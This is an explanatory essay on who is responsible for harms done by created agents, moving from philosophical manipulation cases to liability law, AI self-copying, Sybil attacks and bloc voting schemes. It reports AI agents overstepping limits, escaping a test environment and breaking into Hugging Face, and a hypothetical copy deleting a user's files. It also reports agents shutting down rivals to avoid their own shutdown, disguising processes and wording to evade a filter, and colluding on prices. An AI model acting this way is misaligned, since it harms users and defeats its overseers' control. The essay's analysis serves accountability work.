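| 1 | Neuroscientists alter his brain just before he starts to think about it |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time |
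| 3 | His family and community trained him to reason that way when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic universe |

Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

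Compatibilists have two main replies. Those who take the hard line accept that the cases are alike and conclude that the manipulated agent is responsible. McKenna (2014) defends this reply in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, while granting that the opposite intuition is attractive. John Martin Fischer makes a similar point in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, where he imagines that Ernie has ordinary parents who conceive him with specific hopes about what he will do in thirty years. Fischer thinks their intentions have no bearing on whether the adult Ernie is responsible for his act.

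The soft-line reply looks for a condition of responsibility that Plum meets in some cases but not in others. Demetriou makes this reply to Pereboom's first case in *The Soft-line Solution*. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025), Buckareff argues that when the neuroscientists intervene directly, Plum is no longer exercising his own agency. This is quite persuasive about the first case, but Pereboom could start his argument with the second, where the scientists finish their work decades before the killing. The second case also most closely resembles making an agent.

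Others doubt that the stories show anything about determinism. In *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), Kearns considers four readings of Mele's argument and finds that none threatens compatibilism. Mickelson, who previously published as Demetriou, thinks Ernie's real problem could be luck, because he didn't make himself the kind of person he is. Nobody else does either, whether or not determinism is true.

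Surveys of ordinary people don't settle the matter. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, found that people hold an agent less responsible after somebody has manipulated him. But Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, reports that people's intuitions about zygote cases don't support the zygote argument. Both findings could be right if people see tampering with an adult's mind, but not designing a zygote, as manipulation.

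### Ernie's responsibility and Diana's

Mele's and Pereboom's arguments are about the responsibility of the created or manipulated agent. Deciding whether Ernie is responsible for the killing doesn't automatically settle whether Diana is.

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias think that an agent is responsible for a result only if the agent is its source, meaning the earlier cause that would most reliably have produced the result even if circumstances had been different. They describe a Diana who can correct for almost any disturbance over the thirty years, so she is the source and Ernie isn't responsible. Blomberg replies that Mele's Diana has no such power and only knows that one particular zygote will do what she wants in the actual world. On Deery and Nahmias's theory, Ernie would then be the source, and Diana wouldn't be responsible for a killing she had planned in every detail. Blomberg finds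 this implausible, because someone who knows exactly what will happen doesn't need to be able to correct for anything else.

| View | Is Ernie responsible? | Is Diana responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Hart and Honoré's principle, if Ernie's act counts as free | Yes | No |
| Deery and Nahmias, if Diana can correct for disturbances | No | Yes |
| Deery and Nahmias, if she can't | Yes | No |
| Hard-line compatibilism | Yes | Left open |
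| Blomberg | Left open | Yes, fully |
| Pereboom, if determinism also applies to Diana | No | No |

The hard-line reply and Blomberg's view are compatible, so Diana and Ernie could both be fully to blame. In that case, Diana would not reduce her blame by making Ernie a better reasoner. Under Hart and Honoré's principle she would, because the more freely and thoughtfully Ernie chooses, the better her excuse becomes. That seems wrong when she designed his reasoning to reach the conclusion she wanted.

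### Parents, teachers and founders

Real creators know far less than Diana, but the arguments about her identify several things that matter in ordinary cases too.

The created agent's capacity to choose matters because it determines whether a responsible choice comes between the creator and the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that young children can cause damage without being morally responsible for it. If a three-year-old floods the kitchen, the parents can't use the child's decision as an excuse, though they might be able to if their child were thirty.

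Intention counts most heavily against a creator. Du Bois-Pedain explains why it can matter even when the harm comes about in an unexpected way. An unforeseeable harm gives a person no reason to act differently, but someone aiming at the harm already has a reason to stop. But the intention has to be part of a real plan. A nephew who suggests a cruise to his rich uncle in the hope that the ship will sink hasn't murdered him if it does. Parents who vaguely hope that their baby will one day avenge a family insult seem closer to the nephew than to Diana.

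Zimmerman's and Blomberg's arguments depend largely on foresight. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, an early critic of Hart and Honoré, proposed that the more a person's reaction is to be expected, the less it breaks the connection with whoever prompted it. Parents can expect that a child will sometimes lie or hit people, but they can't usually expect a particular crime decades later. A teacher who trains one student to pick locks for a planned burglary can foresee much more than one who teaches a public course in locksmithing.

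Feinberg also asked how strong a push the person needed. If a slight remark is enough to make someone act, most of the explanation lies in his own character, so the act is mainly his. This test works badly for creators because they may have produced the character as well. Du Bois-Pedain says that a person who knowingly exploits someone's weakness isn't less responsible because it was easy. The same should apply to a person who creates the weakness. Parents choose few of a child's traits and teachers shape only some, so ordinary parents and teachers are much less responsible than Diana or the scientists who program Plum.

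A founder has more control over a company's design than a parent has over a child's, since the founder can write its rules, choose its staff and decide what to reward. The founder may also keep giving orders. In another of Blomberg's cases, Stringer heads a criminal organization and orders a subordinate to kill Mouzone. Some philosophers, including Bazargan-Forward, hold Stringer responsible because he has authorized the subordinate to act for him. Blomberg thinks Stringer's authority matters because it lets him foresee that the subordinate will obey.

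These explanations could have different implications once a founder retires. If responsibility depends on authorization, the founder's may end when nobody acts on the founder's behalf any more. If it depends on foresight, a founder who set up a bonus scheme knowing it would lead later managers to cheat customers is still to blame.

A creator who keeps control over an agent can become responsible for what it does by failing to stop it, even if creating it was innocent. Bazargan-Forward imagines the employee watching helplessly on a security camera as the vandal approaches the bulldozer. If the employee could have switched off the engine from his desk and didn't, he would also be to blame for allowing the damage. On Blomberg's view, Diana is responsible even without continuing control, but only because she could foresee everything from the start.

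### Makers who meant no harm

The positions differ most when the creator intended something good. Suppose Diana makes Ernie so that he will write a great symphony. He writes it, and a year later he freely decides to kill someone.

Suppose first that she foresaw the killing and accepted it for the sake of the music, without intending it. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, Ernie's choice would still normally relieve her of responsibility. Under Zimmerman's argument it would not, because she knew what Ernie would choose. Blomberg's main principle doesn't settle the case, since it covers only harms that the first person both intended and foresaw. But he thinks it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing deserves some, but not full, blame for it.

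If Diana didn't foresee the killing but would have with another hour's calculation, she was negligent. Bazargan-Forward's argument about the bulldozer would then suggest that she owes the critic's family compensation and that Ernie has wronged her as well as the critic. Under a narrower view, which the encyclopedia article on causation calls the risk theory, people are responsible only for the kind of harm whose risk made their conduct careless. This could excuse the doctor in the contraceptive case without relying on the child's free choice, because failing to prescribe an effective contraceptive is careless for risking an unwanted pregnancy, not a murder. But the theory wouldn't excuse Diana if she should have checked specifically whether Ernie would become violent.

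If no amount of care would have revealed the danger, nearly everyone would agree that Diana isn't to blame, though for different reasons. Hart and Honoré would point to Ernie's choice, and Zimmerman would point out that she couldn't have foreseen it. If Ernie turns out to lack the capacity for a free and informed choice, Diana loses Hart and Honoré's excuse but keeps Zimmerman's.

A creator might have to pay for harm done by an agent even if the creator is blameless. The same encyclopedia article distinguishes between being responsible for causing harm and bearing the risk that somebody else will cause it. An employer can owe money for an employee's wrongdoing without having done anything wrong, and a society could put the creator of an agent in the same position.

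## Legal rules that attribute an agent's acts to whoever made or directed it

Courts make people pay for harm that others do, under several rules much older than AI. Depending on the rule, a person may have to pay because he controlled the wrongdoer, benefited from the work, created a danger or was careless himself.

To see how these rules treat created agents, suppose a company deploys the first AI in the cluster to process its data. The AI starts a copy, and the copy deletes Ana's files to make room for its own. Ana wants compensation, but nobody at the company asked for a copy or knew about the files.

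### Control over whoever acts

In English and American criminal law, someone who gets an innocent agent to carry out a crime is as guilty as if she had done it herself. An innocent agent is someone who doesn't know what he is doing or is too young to be responsible. In R v Michael (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old later gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder, even though the poison reached the baby through two people and she had planned on only one. She was the only person in the chain with a guilty mind. Without this rule, people could avoid punishment by using helpers who didn't know about the crime.

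Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that requiring authority protects the principal's choice of whose judgment to rely on.

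The US Supreme Court applied the same principle in Exchange National Bank v. Third National Bank (1884). A Pittsburgh bank asked a New York bank to collect money from a company in Newark, and the New York bank passed the job to a Newark bank. The Newark bank accepted a promise to pay from the company's secretary personally, not from the company. The New York bank had to compensate the Pittsburgh bank for the Newark bank's mistake.

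Control can also make the owner of a company liable for its debts. Owners normally risk only what they have invested, but a court may "pierce the corporate veil" if an owner ignored the company's separate existence and used it as a front for his own business. Limited liability is meant to encourage investment, and an owner who treats the company's money as his own has a weak claim to that protection.

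Controlling a company isn't enough to make someone personally liable for its acts, as Walkovszky v. Carlton (1966) shows. After a taxi injured him in New York, Walkovszky sued Carlton, who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court refused to hold Carlton personally liable on the complaint as written, because dividing a business among many companies was legal and Walkovszky hadn't alleged that Carlton was running the taxis on his own account.

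### States and the armed groups they support

A state can pay and arm a group without directing each of its attacks, so international courts have had to decide how much control makes the state responsible for what the group does. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for the contras' violations of the laws of war only if it had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred, which Nicaragua hadn't proved. The United States was still responsible for its own acts, including arming the rebels.

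The appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a looser test in Tadić (1999), holding that overall control was enough for an organized military group. The state must help coordinate or plan the group's military activity, not just provide money and equipment, but it needn't order any particular act. For individuals and unorganized groups, the chamber still required specific instructions or later approval. In 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected the overall control test because it would make states responsible for too much beyond their own conduct.

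These tests apply to states, but a similar choice arises in the cluster. If the company coordinated the general work of the AI and its copies, it would have overall control of them, even if it had never heard of Ana's files. It would have effective control only if it directed the operation in which the copy deleted the files. A company that wanted to avoid liability under the stricter effective control test could give vaguer instructions. Under the overall control test, it could try to show that the copies were too disorganized to count as a group.

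### Benefit and the scope of employment

An employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act within the scope of employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. The usual justification is that a business that profits from people's work should pay for the accidents typical of that work. The business can also insure against those accidents and has a reason to prevent them.

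In Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital (1995), a technician sexually assaulted a patient after an ultrasound examination. The California Supreme Court held that the hospital was not vicariously liable, because the assault came from the technician's personal motives and was not an outgrowth of his duties.

Some courts put more weight on risk than on the employee's purpose. In Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States (1968), a drunken Coast Guard seaman returned to his ship in a New York drydock and opened the valves that flooded the dock. The court held the government liable even though he wasn't trying to help the Coast Guard, because damage by returning seamen was a characteristic risk of having a crew.

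If the copy in the cluster were an employee, the company would probably be liable under either approach, because the copy deleted the files to continue the company's work. If it had deleted them to secure its own survival, the Restatement test would favor the company, but the reasoning in Bushey might still favor Ana.

### Creating a danger

Some rules can make a person liable even if no one did wrong or was careless. In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), Rylands had contractors build a reservoir on land above some old mine shafts. The water broke through and flooded Fletcher's mine. Rylands hadn't been careless, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had put the land to a non-natural use by bringing onto it something likely to do harm if it escaped, and it had escaped. The rationale is that a person who introduces an unusual danger for his own purposes should pay for the harm it causes,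 since his neighbors had no say in it.

The common law treats animals similarly. The keeper of a wild species is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the keeper of a dog or a horse is traditionally strictly liable only if they knew that the particular animal was dangerous. In Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus (1957), a barking dog frightened an elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer. The circus had to pay even though the elephant was tame.

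Older animal cases also deal with growth in numbers. In Boulston's Case (1597), a man's rabbits multiplied and ate his neighbor's crops. The court held that the neighbor couldn't sue, because the rabbits no longer belonged to the man once they left his land, and the neighbor was free to kill them. But in Farrer v Nelson (1885), a court held the holder of shooting rights liable for overstocking an estate with pheasants that damaged a farmer's crops.

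An AI that copies itself looks more like the rabbits, so the company might not be liable. But the earlier decision relied partly on the neighbor's right to kill the rabbits, and Ana has no right to delete the copies.

### A creator's own carelessness

An employer that carelessly hires or supervises a dangerous person is liable for its own fault, even if the employee acts outside the scope of employment. The test is whether the employer knew, or should have known, that the person was unsuitable given the job's opportunities to do harm. In Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments (1983), a landlord hired an apartment manager with a record of violent crime and gave him a passkey, which he used to enter a tenant's apartment and rape her. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the landlord, who hadn't properly checked the manager's background.

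A person's liability for a result can end when someone else's act intervenes, though philosophers disagree about why. In R v Kennedy (No 2) (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier wasn't guilty of manslaughter, because an informed adult had freely chosen to inject the drug.

In negligence, though, the intervention may be what the careless person should have guarded against. In Stansbie v Troman (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewelry. The decorator had to pay because his duty was to keep thieves out.

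Blycha and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They point out that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens. Because AI agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, a company can foresee that its own agent may do so, and the agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. On this view, the company could be liable for the deleted files if it let its AI start copies without limiting what they could delete.

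### When the agent in the middle is an AI

All of these rules become harder to apply when an AI stands between the company and the copy.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect of having an AI in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent agent | Control | Works through any number of AIs if a human intended the crime, but not if no human did |
| Subagent | Control | The spawning AI can't owe the company anything, so this rule makes nobody answer for the copy |
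| Piercing the veil | Control | Can reach a human owner, but not an AI that runs the company for its own ends |
| Scope of employment | Benefit | The copy can't commit a legal wrong for the company to answer for |
| Escaped dangers | Creation of a risk | Needs no person in the middle, but courts would have to class the AI as a dangerous thing |
| Negligent selection or supervision | Fault | Works if the company should have foreseen the danger from copies |
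| Intervening act | Limits liability for fault | The copy's choice doesn't count as a person's free choice, so it is less likely to excuse the company |

The gap matters most under the scope-of-employment rule. An employer's liability is vicarious, so a court must find that the employee did something wrongful before it makes the employer pay. The official comments to the Restatement treat computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A careful company has to pay if its human employee negligently deletes Ana's files, but if its AI deletes them in the same way, a court may find that nobody was negligent.

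One remedy would be to compare the AI's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI in place of a human. Ana would then have a claim whether the first AI or its copy deleted the files, and nobody would have to decide whether either was a person. But the comparison works less well for acts that have no human equivalent, such as making 899 copies of oneself.

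Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places more of the responsibility on the created agent. He argues that an autonomous agent is responsible for its own choices because it can refuse what others ask of it, and that a cloned human would be autonomous and not the responsibility of the original. Applied to the cluster, this reasoning would excuse the spawning AI. It wouldn't necessarily excuse the company, because Burgess also says that an agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility for it. He suggests that, as AI agents become more complex, people might treat them first as artifacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals.

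It may also be unclear which human was in control. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested AI agents for two weeks, and some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners. If an outsider had persuaded the company's AI to start the copy, a rule based on control would attribute the act to the outsider. A rule based on fault might also hold the company responsible for leaving its AI so easy to persuade.

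### Courts and statutes in late 2026

So far, courts have mostly treated AI systems as part of the business that uses them. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

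In Mobley v. Workday, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that Derek Mobley could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, as an agent of the employers who rejected him. Employers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional task of deciding which applicants to reject. The ruling didn't decide whether any discrimination had occurred. The alleged agent was Workday, a legal person, rather than its software, so the case doesn't show that an AI can be an agent in law.

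Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In Ana's case, the company couldn't escape liability just by saying that the copy had acted on its own, but Ana would still have to establish a reason for holding the company liable.

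The European Union's new Product Liability Directive bases liability mainly on the creation of risk. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it is defective. A third party's act doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if the defect also contributed to the harm.

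This might allow a victim to sue the developer over what a copy did, if an unsafe tendency to copy itself made the original AI defective. It is less clear whether a newly trained successor would still count as the developer's product. The directive covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes data used for professional purposes, so Ana couldn't claim for her work files. She also couldn't claim for getting a smaller share of the cluster, however many copies caused it.

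The largest pending case about AI agents rests mostly on fault. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

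California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. In the complaint, the state rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

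Because the state is suing over OpenAI's own conduct, it doesn't need to show which agent started which. The number of agents could still affect the penalty, which is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a violation by both, the maximum for that attack alone would be $3.5 million.

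Private plaintiffs are also bringing strict liability claims, which don't require them to prove that the defendant was careless. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines negligence claims with claims that OpenAI is strictly liable for a defective design and for failing to warn.

### Giving the AI a company

Arbel and colleagues propose creating the missing person in the middle, an AI-run company they call an A-corp. Its human owner gives a managing AI a secret cryptographic key, which lets it make contracts and spend money for the A-corp. The manager can issue narrower permissions to other AIs. One copy might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with a copy could check its permissions against a public registry.

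Whatever an AI did using the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's own act. Unlike an employer, the A-corp couldn't argue that the AI had acted outside its job. In the cluster, if the copy used such credentials to delete Ana's files, she could sue the A-corp without finding out which AI had decided to delete them.

The human owners would normally lose only what they had invested. They could owe more if they ordered the wrongdoing, negligently created a harmful AI or underfunded the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for harm they couldn't practicably have prevented wouldn't deter anything. But tort law also compensates victims, and Ana would get nothing from an A-corp with no money.

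An AI could make this problem worse by dividing its business among 899 A-corps, much as Carlton allegedly divided his taxis. Arbel and colleagues reply that each A-corp would be costly to register and fund, and that splitting up would hinder operations. They note that AT&T hasn't divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. The reply is weaker in the cluster, where every new A-corp might qualify for an equal share of capacity. Arbel and colleagues are open to making it easier to pierce the corporate veil, or even to unlimited liability, if experience shows a need.

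Many harmful acts don't involve showing anyone credentials. A copy that broke into Ana's account would have no reason to identify its A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration won't be enough, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle doesn't choose whom to deal with. They would eventually require AIs that take significant public actions to work through A-corps, and businesses to check. A business that didn't check might share the liability.

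Arbel and colleagues also consider the worry that a deceptive AI would behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful. They answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can more easily seize assets held in a registered company. To the objection that successful A-corps could gradually leave AIs in control of much of the economy, they reply that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that people would still have the vote. This assumes that people would keep enough political influence to use these powers against very rich companies.

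### Registering replicants

Blycha and colleagues would leave AIs without legal personality. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), published in November 2026, each AI is a registered legal object tied to a responsible person or company. Any agent that an AI creates counts as a "replicant", whether it is a copy or has a different function. An AI and its replicants form a "collection" if they act under authority from one responsible person.

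AULA accepts that the rule about appointing subagents doesn't govern an AI that creates another, because an AI isn't an agent in law. But it suggests that the reason for the rule may apply more strongly to AIs, since an AI can create subagents faster than any principal could review them. AULA instead has the responsible person consent in advance, through a legal instrument that sets out whether the AI may create other agents, for what purpose and how many. Software checks this instrument before each creation and records the new agent under its creator. The new agent's credential derives from its creator's.

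If the copy that deleted Ana's files had such a record, an investigator could trace it to the first AI and then to the company. The instrument could also make the company liable for the acts of any replicant that its AI created without registration, which would fill the gap in the law of subagents by contract. However, Ana isn't a party to the contract, so she might still need to rely on tort law or a statute. Blycha and colleagues call it a live question whether deployers should be strictly liable for their AI agents. They warn that strict liability would discourage people from using AI agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

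AULA can't stop someone from copying an AI with publicly available weights onto unregistered hardware. Banks and other registered businesses could refuse to deal with such a copy, and people could revoke the authority of the AI that created it, if they knew which one it was. Blycha and colleagues expect several layers of control to reduce harm more than any single layer, but simulations comparing the combinations are still to come. They also warn against delay, because nobody could trace a replicant to its creator if both began running before registration was required.

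## Treating agents with the same creator as one bloc

Blycha and colleagues group an AI with its replicants so that investigators can identify who must pay for harm. An institution could also group them before any harm occurs, by giving the whole group a single budget, share or vote.

In the cluster, the AI and its copies would together hold one of 101 shares of the capacity. The people would keep the other 100 shares, or about 99%, however many copies the AI made. With 899 copies, each of the 900 AIs would get about 0.0011%. In an election for administrator, the AIs would together have one vote against the people's 100.

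Unlike a fee, this rule doesn't require anyone to estimate what a copy is worth to the AI, because an extra copy gives it no additional capacity or votes. The AI can still start a hundred helpers to read files, as long as they run on its own share of capacity.

Bloc treatment only stops an AI from gaining votes by copying itself. The copies could still talk to all 100 people at once before the election, and people the AI paid for support would keep their own votes. The rule also doesn't limit the number of creators. If 100 other creators each registered one AI, the people's share of the vote would fall to about half.

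### Proving where an account came from

Treating agents with the same creator as one bloc fails if the AI can register its copies as unrelated newcomers. Computer scientists call posing as many parties a Sybil attack. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) studies networks in which computers exchange messages without a trusted authority to verify who controls each one.

One defense is for the cluster to send each new account a different puzzle that takes about half a million guesses to solve, and allow just enough time for a weak computer to finish one. But an AI with fifty times that computing power could solve fifty puzzles and pass as fifty users. If the cluster tested newcomers one after another, the AI could reuse the same hardware and register any number of accounts.

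Another defense is to have existing users vouch for newcomers. If three must vouch for each newcomer, an AI with three accounts can vouch for any number of others. If users run their tests at different times, even an AI that can solve only one puzzle at a time can show a different false identity to each group of three users and get 33 identities accepted among 100 users.

Douceur concluded that a large network can't prevent such attacks without a central authority. Without one, participants would need nearly equal resources and would have to test every identity in the system at the same time. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that he doesn't say how the authority would ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive. The authority must also cancel lost and stolen identities.

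Copies of an AI are harder to detect than ordinary Sybil identities. Douceur's tests are meant to expose one computer posing as many, but 899 copies on 899 rented machines could pass every test because each has its own computer. No puzzle would reveal that they have the same creator, so the authority needs a record, made when each agent starts, of who started it.

### Rules that extra identities cannot exploit

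An institution could instead choose a rule that makes extra identities useless. Suppose the cluster allocates capacity in proportion to payment, and the AI and 100 others each pay $1. The AI gets 1/101 of the capacity, even if it spreads its dollar over 900 accounts. But if it paid $900, it would get 90% without making any copies. To ensure that nobody gains by splitting or merging accounts, the rule must give an account with twice the money exactly twice the share, so it can't also give everyone an equal share regardless of payment.

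The known voting rules of this kind have a different drawback. In 2008 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worked out which rules treat all options alike and never reward a voter for casting extra votes or for staying away. With two options, the most responsive such rule adopts an option that everybody supports and otherwise decides by a fair coin toss. The AI would gain nothing from its copies, but its single vote against the people's 100 would already give it an even chance of winning.

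### Discounting agents that are closely linked

Bloc treatment can also be partial, with a discount that depends on how closely agents are linked. This idea comes from work on quadratic funding, a scheme for topping up donations with public money that Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018. If donor i gives c_i to a project, the project receives

(Σ_i √c_i)² = Σ_i c_i + Σ_{i≠j} √(c_i c_j).

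The first sum on the right is the donations, and the second is the subsidy, which grows with the number of pairs of donors. If the AI gives its own project $9 from one account, there are no pairs and the project gets $9. If it splits the same $9 into one-cent donations from 900 accounts, the project gets $8,100.

Buterin suggested in 2019 that the subsidy for a pair of donors should shrink the more the two support the same projects. In a simplified version, each pair's subsidy is multiplied by 1 − r, where r is 0 for unrelated donors and 1 for donors who count as one. With an r of 0.9, the project would still get $818 for the AI's $9, because 900 accounts form so many pairs. The total falls to $9 only if r is 1, so that all the accounts are treated as one bloc.

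A discount can work much better for votes. Weyl, Puja Ohlhaver and Buterin proposed in 2022 that voters with highly correlated credentials should get less weight. One way to calculate the weight is a formula that statisticians use to work out how many independent answers a survey of similar people is worth:

W = m / (1 + (m − 1)r).

Here m is the number of linked agents and W is their combined weight. The table applies this formula to the AI and its 899 copies, with each person counting as 1.

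| Link between the AIs, r | Combined weight of 900 AIs | The people's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 90 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 99% |

The combined weight can't exceed 1/r, so even a link of 0.01 limits any number of copies to the weight of 100 people.

But people are linked too. If r were also 0.1 among the 100 people, their combined weight would be only 9.2, slightly less than that of the 900 AIs. Trade unions and religious minorities would lose influence because their members agree with one another. To avoid this, a designer could discount only created agents, but would then need to know which accounts those agents control.

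If r depends on behavior, an AI can also disguise the link. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents with the same model and similar contexts often act alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared program the same name. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to vary more, so an AI might lower r just by giving each copy a different history.

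### What evidence existing law requires

Several areas of law already treat separate parties as one, to stop them from avoiding a rule by dividing themselves up.

EU competition law treats companies under common control as a single economic unit. The European Commission fined the Dutch chemicals company Akzo Nobel and four of its subsidiaries €20.99 million over a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. In Akzo Nobel v Commission (2009), the Court of Justice held that if a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the Commission may presume that the parent exercises decisive influence over it. The parent can rebut this by showing that the subsidiary decides its own conduct on the market. If the parent owns a smaller stake, the Commission normally has to prove decisive influence from the economic, organizational and legal links between the companies.

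US securities law groups investors by joint action instead of ownership. Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a public company's voting shares must disclose it, and investors who act as a group to buy, hold or sell shares count as one person. Ten investors with 0.6% each would have to disclose their combined 6% if they acted as a group. Their agreement can be informal, and a court can infer it from circumstances such as meetings followed by coordinated purchases. Buying the same shares at the same time isn't enough by itself.

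Britain's Takeover Code combines the two approaches. A buyer whose purchase brings its holding to 30% of a company's votes must normally offer to buy all the other shares, and the holdings of anyone acting in concert with the buyer count towards the 30%. Acting in concert means cooperating, under a formal or informal understanding, to gain control of the company or frustrate a bid. The Code presumes that certain connected parties, such as close relatives and companies in the same group, are acting in concert unless they show otherwise.

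A test based on agreement could miss a lot of coordination between copies of an AI. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a simulated market and had each maximize its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. The first would be easy to recognize as an agreement, but the second looks like parallel conduct. A rebuttable presumption based on origin, like the one in Akzo Nobel, would cover both if the agents had the same creator.

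### Whether the developer, the customer or the spawning AI heads the bloc

An agent may have a developer, a customer who deploys it and an AI that started it, and any of them could count as the creator that defines its bloc. Suppose each of the 100 people in the cluster starts three AIs, each of those AIs makes two copies, and all 900 AIs run one developer's model.

| Head of the bloc | Number of shares | The people's joint share |
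|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no pooling) | 1,000 | 10% |
| The spawning AI | 400 | 25% |
| The customer, with a separate share for the customer's AIs | 200 | 50% |
| The developer | 101 | 99% |
| The customer, with the AIs inside the customer's own share | 100 | 100%, which the people divide with their AIs |

If a bloc consists of an AI and the agents it spawns, a customer can get more capacity by starting more AIs directly. If a bloc contains all of a developer's AIs and their agents, people are well protected, but the AIs of 100 unrelated users have to compete for one share. For a popular model, millions of users could be competing, and one person's heavy use would slow everyone else's agents. The developer might also get to decide who uses the share.

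Treating all of a developer's agents as one unit could also have a perverse effect in competition law. A parent company and a subsidiary it controls can't form a cartel with each other, because they legally count as one business. If the agents in Anthropic's market worked for competing shops, the same reasoning could excuse price-fixing between them as the developer's internal affair.

The last row seems the best default for capacity and votes. Each person has 1% of the cluster and can run any number of agents on it. The 1.5 million agents on Moltbook would have formed about 17,000 blocs, one for each owner. But a customer could register companies to get more shares, and the rule doesn't cover an AI that has no customer. The agents of different customers might also act together, because they share a goal of their own or make the same mistakes. A partial discount for agents that run the same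 model would limit this.

### When copies work against each other

Treating copies as one bloc seems odd if they are rivals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes such a case, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026). Anthropic assigned mathematics problems to several agents running its Mythos 5 model, but accidentally made them share files, tools and a limited number of calls to other software. The agents shut down others that were using the same resources, while trying to avoid being shut down themselves.

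Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (June 2026) reports that some agents disguised the names of their processes, launched decoys or wrote background scripts to kill duplicates. This was the only case of its kind that Anthropic had observed. Some of the behavior came from a misunderstanding, as some agents wrongly believed that a filter was reacting to words in their reasoning and adopted a "disguised vocabulary".

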